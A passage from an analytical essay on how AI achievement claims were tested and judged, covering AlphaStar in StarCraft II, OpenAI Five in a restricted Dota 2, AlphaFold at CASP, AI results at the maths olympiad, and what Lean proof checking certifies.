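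MaNa played the camera version live on the day of the announcement and won. He kept threatening AlphaStar's base with a flying transport, and it marched its whole army back and forth in response. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that the program lost as soon as it had to play without one of its superhuman advantages. But the camera may not have been the reason. This version had trained for seven days, half as long as the ones that beat MaNa. By Korzekwa's count, versions with about that much training had lost 94% of their internal games against the later ones. Every version may also have had the same weakness, which MaNa needed six games to find. One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

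### The blind test on the European ladder

DeepMind then tightened the conditions and tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the online service of the game's publisher, Blizzard. The service ranks players on a ladder and matches them with opponents of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues describe the new set-up:

- AlphaStar saw full details only of the area under its camera, and each camera movement counted as an action.
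- It could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, compared with 50 in December, if DeepMind counted actions in the same way.
- About 110 milliseconds passed between an event and the program's response. AlphaStar also chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later.
- It played all three races against all three, on four maps.

The new cap is looser than it sounds. DeepMind explained that a single action can include selecting units, choosing a command and picking a target, so the game's own counter may register it as three. The counter could therefore show up to 22 × 3 × 12 = 792 APM, and nothing prevented the program from using its whole allowance in one second. In practice, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 APM, depending on the race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. People waste many of their actions, as Rock Paper Shotgun's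 *I spoke to Google about their AI* noted, so this comparison understates the machine's advantage. Korzekwa offers better evidence from recordings that players had posted of suspected AlphaStar games. The peaks he saw reached only 380 APM, and they did not occur in battle.

The limits also seem to have changed how AlphaStar played. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier program often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more varied soon after DeepMind restricted its speed. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that letting the program act faster made it weaker. They suggested that it spent its training perfecting battle control and learned fewer strategies.

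AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any group of units directly, while people rely on control groups, keyboard shortcuts they set up in advance. It could aim at points outside its camera view more accurately than a person, though it was less accurate inside the view. It also received some facts that people have to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades.

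DeepMind described the conditions as "professionally approved". The professional was TLO, who said that playing against the program felt "very fair". He had lost to the earlier version, so he was well placed to notice the difference. But he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper, so a professional with no part in the project would have been a better judge.

Players could opt in to the experiment from July 2019, but DeepMind did not tell them when they were facing AlphaStar, so that they would play as usual. According to Scientific American, some players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings of those games showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. Korzekwa adds that the suspected accounts never used control groups, and that he had not known any strong player to do without them.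 Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat one of these accounts and realized from the recording afterwards that his opponent had probably been AlphaStar.

DeepMind stopped this stage of the test early, while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. It tested the final version on several accounts and switched between them to avoid detection. That version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Because the ladder gives a successful player stronger opponents, the rating is more informative than the win rate. Blizzard's model gives the chance that player A beats player B as approximately

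*P* = Φ((*r*A − *r*B) / 568),

where *r*A and *r*B are their ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated TLO's rating from his latest 200 matches. They got 6,334, while Battle.net gave him 6,336. The formula can therefore estimate how the final AlphaStar would have done against him.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Estimated chance of beating TLO |
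|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These estimates are rough, since each AlphaStar rating depends on only 30 games. Still, TLO would have been the favourite under the new conditions, although he had lost 5–0 in December, when he played an unfamiliar race against a faster program that could see the whole map.

### How Grandmaster became the criterion

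AlphaStar's ratings put it in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, which leaves well over a hundred people ahead of it in Europe alone.

According to Korzekwa's timeline, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in March 2018 that he did not know whether the program would be able to beat the best human players. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement presented the defeat of a top professional as the achievement and did not make Grandmaster the goal. In October, DeepMind wrote that it had since taken on "a much greater challenge", playing the full game at Grandmaster level under the new conditions. But in January it had already estimated the rating of the version that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, well above what Grandmaster required. DeepMind had made the conditions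 much harder but accepted a lower level of play as success.

There is a good case for using the rank, which came from Blizzard's rating system, covered every race, and reflected 90 games against many different opponents. The December result came from only ten games against two invited players. Vinyals and colleagues called AlphaStar the first program to reach the top league of a widely played professional video game "without simplification of the game". The evidence supports that statement, but it would show that the whole StarCraft II challenge was complete only if the challenge required nothing more than reaching the top league.

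Dave Churchill, the AI researcher who disputed that claim, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind's own ratings support that assessment. His other objection, that unfamiliar strategies could beat AlphaStar, is harder to assess.

DeepMind had tried to deal with this in training by keeping a league of past and present versions of AlphaStar. The main versions practised against the whole league, especially those they found hardest to beat. Other versions, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main ones, which then had to learn to correct them. As training went on, the main versions also did better against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league.

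However, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the ladder test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Keeping the accounts secret made the rating more trustworthy, but also prevented anyone from seeking the program out for a series of games. Korzekwa watched recordings in which AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with failing plans. MaNa said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The later attacks on Go programs that had also trained against themselves make Churchill's concern more plausible.

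### Simplifying Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. The teams pick their heroes before play starts, from a pool of 117 in 2019, so knowing which heroes work well together is a large part of the skill.

OpenAI started with a much smaller task, the one-on-one game, which involves no teamwork. In August 2017 its program beat Danil Ishutin, a leading professional known as Dendi. When OpenAI let people at the tournament play against a version of the program, they found several odd strategies that beat it, according to the AI researcher Alex Irpan. OpenAI followed with a five-player program, OpenAI Five, in June 2018, and then restored parts of the game that it had removed.

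| Part of the game | June 2018 | Benchmark match, early August 2018 | The International, late August 2018 | Match against OG, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five for both teams | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Wards (which reveal parts of the map), invisibility, and Roshan (a monster that drops a valuable reward) | Removed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couriers, which carry items to heroes | Five that opponents could not kill | Five that opponents could not kill | One | One |
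| Summoned units and illusions | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The limit on heroes made the biggest difference. In its rules for the August benchmark, OpenAI listed 18 permitted heroes. The number of ways to choose two opposing teams from them is

C(18,5) × C(13,5) = 8,568 × 1,287 ≈ 11 million,

where C(*n*,5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from *n*. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning with each of these line-ups, and then searched them for the best picks. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2.2 × 10^16 line-ups, roughly two billion times as many, and this method would not work. The limit also made most of what professionals knew about the other heroes useless.

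The benchmark match showed how much the choice of heroes mattered. OpenAI (2018) reported that its program beat a team ranked above 99.95% of players by two games to one. After the teams picked heroes for the first game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. For the third game, the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up for the program, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost.

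Later that month OpenAI Five played two games at The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year. It lost the first to paiN Gaming, which OpenAI described as one of the top 18 teams in the world, and the second to a team of Chinese stars. Three conditions had changed since the benchmark: the opponents were much better, a third party had chosen the line-ups, and, as WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* reported, each team had a single courier. Nobody can tell from the results which change mattered most. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) said it was perhaps unfair to compare the August matches, because the rules changed so often.

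OpenAI said in *The International 2018* (2018) that it had removed the last major restriction separating its version of the game from what most professionals would consider real Dota. That restriction concerned the couriers, but teams still had only 18 heroes to choose from.

### The win over OG

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five won two games in a row against OG, the team that had won The International in 2018. A team exactly as good as OG would do that a quarter of the time. But according to Irpan, OpenAI also announced private 2–0 wins over three other professional teams, which makes eight wins in a row. An evenly matched team would have only a 1 in 256 chance of that. Irpan noted that one ranking had OG in 11th place by then, but he did not think this mattered much, because he expected that the program could beat the top teams too with more training.

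When it announced the victory, OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International to eight times as much computing power for training. It had also spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the program played the new ones only about as well as someone in the top 5% of players. Its play with them was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. This suggests that with even eight more heroes, the program would not have been ready for OG in April.

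The machine also had advantages. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain that five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. At every step, each copy received all the information available to its team, while a person has to click around the map to see it. Hand-written rules handled buying items and steering the courier. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that likened the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

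OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds before the August 2018 benchmark, and by the end it averaged 217. Berner and colleagues give the typical human figure as about 250 and did not believe that the remaining differences significantly biased the comparison. DeepMind's results are a reason to doubt this, since Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar became weaker when it had to use a camera.

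### Four days of open play

After the match, OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, known as N0tail, said that his team would take at least one game out of five and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Two days after the match, OpenAI announced that it would retire the program from competition. Before retiring it, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21, in an event called Arena, to find out how far people could exploit the program or beat it reliably.

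OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games in which the human team gave up. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. The 99.4% figure is a share of games, but Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) said the program had defeated 99.4% of challengers, and Berner and colleagues wrote in one place that it beat 99.4% of human players. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once, so about 99.1% of teams never beat it.

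These rates mostly reflect results against ordinary players, so the program's losses are better evidence of its weaknesses. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came after 459 games, by Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Another team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would do that only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a method that worked.

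ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identified the method as split-pushing, in which players attack several parts of the map at once and avoid group fights. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing probably denied it the fights it was best at.

Few other teams won more than once. Engadget mentions three that won three games in a row, but this does not fit OpenAI's totals. Apart from the ten-game streak, the other 28 teams had 32 wins, so only four were repeat wins, and three three-game streaks would require six.

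Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-programmed opponents. That was a fair description of Arena's four days, since only one team was known to have beaten the program repeatedly. But Arena closed before other teams had much time to copy that team's strategy, so it is unclear how many could have used it.

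### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI called its program "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game". The claim is accurate, since OG held the title and the match was public. But it omits that the match used a restricted version of Dota 2, so a reader would naturally assume that the champions had lost at the game they normally play. OpenAI disclosed the 17-hero limit further down in the same announcement.

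Berner and colleagues disclosed the missing heroes and items near the start of their paper, but they also called the program's performance "superhuman". For the restricted game, the wins over four professional teams support that description if it means beating strong players who have had little chance to study the program. It is too strong if it means that no human team could beat the program reliably, because one team had already won ten games in a row.

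When Vinyals and colleagues compared the two projects, they noted that OpenAI had simplified some rules, allowed only some of the heroes, used hand-written code for parts of the game and given its program no camera. They were writing about a competitor, but OpenAI had reported most of these facts itself. The comparison omits the main point in OpenAI's favour, that its program had beaten the reigning champions and AlphaStar had not.

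## Protein folding: a score kept by outsiders

On November 30, 2020, DeepMind said that its program AlphaFold had solved a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology, predicting the shape of a protein. This time outsiders ran the test. DeepMind had entered AlphaFold in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which computational biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers choose the proteins, and independent scientists score the predictions. Few people doubted AlphaFold's score, but many disagreed about which problem it had solved.

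A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, should fully determine the shape, so a computer could in principle predict the shape from the sequence. Laboratories find shapes by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays off crystals, but a single protein can take years. DeepMind's announcement *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that scientists had determined about 170,000 structures but knew the sequences of 180 million proteins.

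### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods worked poorly in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of the successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the researchers already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP to rule this out. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished or still unsolved. Teams typically have three weeks to return predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. The assessors know each team only by a number. In DeepMind's StarCraft II ladder test, by contrast, the opponents did not know whom they were facing.

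The early results were poor. In 1997 the New York Times headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and overall progress largely stopped between the fifth round and the twelfth, in 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won, though its program produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

CASP took some parts of the completion claim out of DeepMind's hands and left others.

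| Part | What CASP controlled | What DeepMind controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which proteins to predict | The decision to take up protein structure as a challenge |
| Criterion | The scoring method, and an informal mark for experimental accuracy | Whether reaching that mark on most proteins justified the word "solution" |
| Conditions | Deadlines and the secrecy of the answers | Staff, computing power, and whether to enter as an automatic server |
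| Judge | Independent assessors | Nothing |
| Declaration | The organisers' own press release and papers | The company's announcement |
| Aftermath | Publication of all the predictions, and further rounds | When to explain the method and release the program |

DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold as a server, so the rules let its staff use the longer deadline and intervene manually. But it could not hide a bad result or choose a sympathetic assessor, and CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment they assess. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, is now on CASP's scientific advisory board, along with academic competitors such as David Baker, but the board does not score the predictions.

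The assessors also checked whether the winner had cheated. In August 2020 they and the organisers met online to discuss group 427, whose predictions were astonishingly good. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues entered as a target a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade, despite having X-ray data, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold, sent in a model accurate enough for Lupas's team to finish the structure. The model scored about 80 out of 100, and the next best group's scored about 55.

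### The Global Distance Test

CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which compares the predicted and experimental positions of one backbone carbon atom in each amino acid. Biologists call an amino acid in a chain a residue. A program lays one structure over the other and finds the percentage of residues that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms (Å) of their true position. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond between two carbon atoms. The score is the mean of the four percentages:

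GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage within 1 Å, and so on. If 70% of residues are within 1 Å, 88% within 2 Å, 97% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is

(70 + 88 + 97 + 100) / 4 = 88.75.

A residue within 1 Å gets full marks, one 3 Å off gets half, and one more than 8 Å off gets none. Random predictions score about 20. A score of about 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

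Two different models can both score 90. In one, 90% of residues are within 1 Å and the rest are off by more than 8 Å, perhaps because the program misplaced a loose end of the chain. In the other, every residue is within 2 Å but 40% are off by more than 1 Å. The score also leaves out side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry.

In its announcement, DeepMind cited Moult for the view that a score of around 90 is "informally considered" competitive with experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain the figure's origin in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round. Experiments contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would be very unlikely to score 100. In earlier rounds, the trend line through the best scores had reached about 90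 for the easiest proteins, and the organisers took this as roughly the limit. They therefore inferred the threshold from the scores of prediction programs, which is less direct than measuring how closely two experiments on the same protein agree.

In 2020 the trend line for the easiest proteins reached about 95, so 90 was not the limit. Lupas and colleagues put experimental accuracy at 95 and above, as does the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi. By that stricter standard, AlphaFold's typical prediction was very good but not quite as accurate as an experiment.

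Above a score of 90, it becomes hard to tell whether the prediction or the experiment is wrong. The organisers said the remaining differences were about as large as experimental errors and the small variations in a protein's shape. One assessor looked at 105 residues, from seven proteins, where the best models differed from experiment. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. In another case, the best models fitted the laboratory's measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did.

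### The result

The 2020 round drew 97 research groups, and the assessors divided the proteins into 96 units for scoring. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and about two thirds of the targets scored above 90. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives among the known structures, its median was 87.0. Other groups beat it on only four targets.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) wrote that he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that it had reached a median of about 80. He had also wondered whether the proteins were unusually easy that year, but the organisers found them harder than those in the previous few rounds. The other groups' results also suggest that the proteins were not easy, since on the hardest targets AlphaFold usually scored above 80 and the next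 best model below 60.

Five of AlphaFold's 93 predictions scored below 70, and these low scores also had partial explanations. Two were for proteins whose structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on flexible proteins. The other three were for proteins that normally form part of a larger complex, and AlphaFold predicted each chain alone, without information about the rest of the complex.

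### What DeepMind and the organisers announced

DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology" and correctly said that CASP's organisers had recognised it as such. The organisers' press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), used almost the same words in its title. Further down, the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych made the narrower claim that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". The targets did not include complexes, in which several proteins join together, according to a note in the release. In the 2021 overview, the organisers limited the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", meaning those with a stable shape.

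DeepMind also listed unsolved problems near the end of its post, including complexes, exact side-chain positions, and how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules. So the company and the organisers agreed on the limits, but neither mentioned them in their headlines.

The name "protein folding problem" also caused confusion. DeepMind defined the problem as figuring out what shapes proteins fold into, which AlphaFold does predict. But DeepMind's post also quoted Moult as describing the problem as "how do proteins fold up" and saying that DeepMind had produced a solution, which many readers would take to mean that AlphaFold had explained the process of folding. Chemistry World's *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function* noted that many headlines in early December announced what looked like a solution to the folding problem. The misunderstanding persisted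 in July 2026, when Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* described the problem AlphaFold had solved as "how amino acids automatically fold into complex 3D shapes".

### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

AlQuraishi listed five problems that people call protein folding:

- Predicting the structure of a single domain, a compact unit within a protein
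- Predicting the structure of a whole protein, which may have several domains
- Predicting the structure of a complex of several proteins
- Predicting the main shapes that one protein can switch between
- Predicting the path a protein takes as it folds

He thought AlphaFold had solved the second problem for ordinary proteins, given the sequences of related proteins to work from. Complexes, and perhaps proteins that change shape, now needed engineering more than new science, he thought. He called the folding path "a completely different problem" and could not say whether solving it would take five years or a hundred.

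Some scientists thought that predicting a protein's structure would require knowing the path it takes as it folds. In the late 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a typical protein has too many possible shapes, perhaps 10^300, to try them all, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. He concluded that a protein must follow a specific path. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) call this argument fallacious. A protein's energy falls steadily as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape much as a slope guides a ball downhill. They also point out that many proteins designed without a specified folding path still fold properly.

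If they are right, a program can predict the final shape without modelling how the protein gets there. This supports DeepMind's claim as the company defined the problem. It doesn't explain how real proteins fold or why some misfold, and AlphaFold was not built to explain either.

Lupas and colleagues gave a split answer on whether DeepMind had solved the folding problem. They said it could now deduce the structure of most proteins from their sequences, and they dismissed as semantics the objection that a solution must bring understanding. But they said the whole problem remained unsolved, because a sequence also determines how the protein folds, moves and recognises its partners. This second answer weakens their dismissal. The dispute was largely about what "folding" covers, and it mattered because a reader who took the word in its wider sense would have believed something false.

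### The critics

ZME Science (2020) reported that Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at the California Institute of Technology, considered AlphaFold an important step but did not think protein folding was solved. Other critics gave more specific reasons.

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected that a third of the predictions had fallen short of experimental accuracy, and that nobody could be sure which ones until the experimental structures arrived. The second objection is weaker because AlphaFold also estimated the error at each residue. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) report that these estimates scored 0.91 out of 1, so users could often tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

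Curry also argued that drug designers need atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å. DeepMind gave AlphaFold's average error as 1.6 Å. AlQuraishi's figures show that this was the median for the backbone and that the median for all atoms was 2.1 Å. AlQuraishi agreed that nobody would design drugs with AlphaFold soon. The objection was sound, but it concerns what the predictions can be used for, and biologists can use structures that are too imprecise for drug design.

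The best models scored at least 80 on three quarters of the hardest targets, which largely eases the further worry that a program trained on known structures would fail on unfamiliar ones.

In *DeepMind and CASP14*, written days after the announcement, the crystallographer John Helliwell noted that about a third of all proteins contain metals and that predicting which metal binds where remained unsolved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) observed that AlphaFold had accurately modelled the parts of three proteins that hold zinc or haem, an iron-containing molecule, but that its models did not include the zinc or haem itself.

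Another objection was that AlphaFold looks up the sequences of related proteins, which a folding protein cannot do. The organisers replied that its accuracy on the hardest targets did not fall when few relatives were available. DeepMind's own larger test found that accuracy did fall with fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions from a single sequence were still accurate. The organisers' result shows that AlphaFold needed relatives less than earlier programs did, but not that it could do without them. The organisers have since accepted part of the objection by including proteins with few known relatives in their 2026 list of "critical weaknesses" in current methods.

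### Publishing the method

AlQuraishi thought that DeepMind's scores justified the claim, but he criticised its presentation at the December 2020 conference, which he said "barely resembled a methods talk". The organisers agreed that it gave less detail than they expected. The missing detail did not affect the score, because the assessors judge the predicted structures, not the programs, but it meant that nobody else could yet try AlphaFold on proteins of their own choosing.

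DeepMind corrected this the following year by publishing the full method and much of the code. It also opened a free database that now holds more than 200 million predicted structures. Laboratories could then check the program against their own experiments, a chance DeepMind never gave outsiders with AlphaGo. Those experiments go far beyond the 96 units in the original test.

### Later rounds

The claim about single proteins has held up well. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024. They believe predictions for most proteins already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers single proteins in the 2024 round, calls single-domain fold prediction "nearly solved"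 and reports that no fold was missed.

Still, 21 of the 54 units in that assessment had a best score below 90, about the same share as in 2020. All but three came from proteins at least 500 residues long. Some of the shortfall may be experimental error, but large proteins are clearly harder. A reader would not expect this from the terms "solved" or "single proteins".

Results on other problems have been less even.

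| Problem | Result in the 2024 round |
|---|---|
| Protein complexes | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which residues touch, after a huge gain in 2022 |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Better than older methods, but often short of experimental accuracy |
| RNA | Almost always poor without a known related structure |
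| Molecules with more than one shape | Reasonable models of both shapes, by some groups, for five of ten targets |

The figures in the last row come from *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*. They support AlQuraishi's forecast better for complexes than for moving proteins. The gain on complexes in 2022 came directly from adapting AlphaFold's methods, as one would expect if the remaining work was engineering. There is much less experimental data on molecules that switch between shapes, and predicting those shapes may require new ideas.

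In 2026 the organisers made the test harder. In CASP's call for targets, they asked laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA, very large proteins and other cases where current methods struggle. As a rule of thumb, they said, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 version, can model it well. The change was fair because the organisers explained it in advance and did not withdraw their verdict on the earlier problem. However, it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, so a lower median in 2026 would not mean that prediction had got worse.

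The organisers presented the 2026 results at a conference in Rome that began on November 30. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their models. The report relies on the supercomputing centre and gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so readers cannot tell whether the winning antibody predictions were good or only better than the rest. Competitors can still choose which results to publicise, even when outsiders do the scoring.

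General-purpose AI has also begun to take on the task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found in December that the best coding agents could predict structures reasonably well when they had access to sequence and structure databases. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at picking their own best attempts.

### A prize and a disbanded team

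In 2024 Jumper and Hassabis shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold2, the version that won CASP in 2020. The prize is strong evidence that other scientists valued the work highly, but it adds little evidence that the problem was solved, because a prize committee does not run a new test.

DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, the Financial Times reported in July 2026. Some members had moved to other Google projects or to its drug-discovery company, and Jumper had announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* concluded that the project had largely achieved its aim "by the benchmark the company chose". Moult told the magazine that DeepMind had picked the problem because it could show "in a clean way", to itself and everyone else, whether it had succeeded.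 He added that the problems of predicting how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, told the Financial Times that the company had focused for nine years on grand challenges with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The end of the AlphaFold team matters less than the retirement of Deep Blue did, because AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still available and other groups have built their own versions of the program.

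## Mathematics and general intelligence: who confirms the claims made since 2025

CASP's assessors could compare each prediction with a structure found by experiment and had nothing to gain from a high score. Since 2025, developers' largest claims have been about mathematics and general intelligence. The judges of these claims have ranged from a contest's official markers to the company making the claim. A computer program checked OpenAI's September 2026 proof about fluid flow.

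### Marking the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants write full proofs, so the markers, called coordinators, have to judge arguments rather than compare answers with a key. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

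A year later OpenAI and DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. Their language models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The programmer Simon Willison noted that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
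|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three former medallists, who marked separately and then had to agree | The contest's coordinators, using the same criteria as for students |
| Preparation | A general-purpose model that OpenAI said it had not optimised for the contest | Extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and general hints on IMO problems |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
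| Announcement | Saturday, July 19, 2025 | Monday, July 21, 2025 |

In a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI called the company's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) result a "longstanding grand challenge in AI". According to Scientific American, 35 was the lowest score that earned gold, and 26 students scored higher. The choice of grader mattered a good deal, because if the medallists who graded for OpenAI missed one small gap that the IMO's coordinators would have penalised, the true result was a silver medal.

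OpenAI reduced this risk by posting the proofs, so that any mathematician could mark them again. But neither published proofs nor official marking can show how a model produced its answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president confirming DeepMind's score, but add in a note that the review did not extend to "our system, processes, or underlying model". Readers therefore had only each company's word that its model had no outside help.

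The organisers were unhappy about the timing of OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, an AI company in the official group, said the IMO Board had asked participants to hold their results until July 28. OpenAI was not in that group, and its researcher Noam Brown said that a board member had asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a forum discussion, includes a second-hand report that the announcement came before the closing ceremony. It also quotes a coordinator who said the jury and coordinators generally felt that OpenAI had been "rude and inappropriate".

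The quarrel does not affect whether the proofs are right, but it shows a disadvantage of accepting an outside judge. DeepMind had to wait for the organisers' permission to announce its result, while OpenAI got the first headlines. Brown said that the IMO had never offered OpenAI official marking for the ordinary-language contest, and had invited it only to a formal-language version, which it declined.

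At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, AI systems earned perfect scores in the official marking for the first time. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the Chinese social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, while *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) credits both RedNote and Huawei. Seven of the 666 students also scored the full 42 points. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer by a deadline, and could not let people intervene. The organisers could enforce the first two conditions, but the third depended largely on trust.

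InternetUA also reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other leading models and said that all of them scored 42. His private test is much weaker evidence than official marks. Still, with several systems at or near the maximum score, the olympiad is now of little use for comparing the best ones.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Research mathematics has no marking scheme, and referees may need months to read a long proof. A proof checker can take over one part of their work, making sure that every step follows. In Lean, a widely used checker, the process has three stages:

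1. A person or a program defines every object the theorem mentions and states the theorem in those terms.
2. The author supplies a proof, which Lean expands into elementary steps.
3. A small program, the kernel, tests whether each step obeys fixed rules of logic. One bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a computer program never adds a number to a word. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or the length of the argument. A reader has to trust a few standard axioms and the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list shows whether the author used a placeholder to fill a gap in the proof.

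OpenAI's later work illustrates the value of formal checking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on October 6 the company released a large set of mathematical results, many of them with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others that day. The kernel would have rejected the sign error, so the faulty argument had presumably not been formally checked in full.

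The kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot check whether that statement means what a reader thinks it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, a convention that makes formal work easier. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem about fractions that looks like the textbook version but differs slightly from it.

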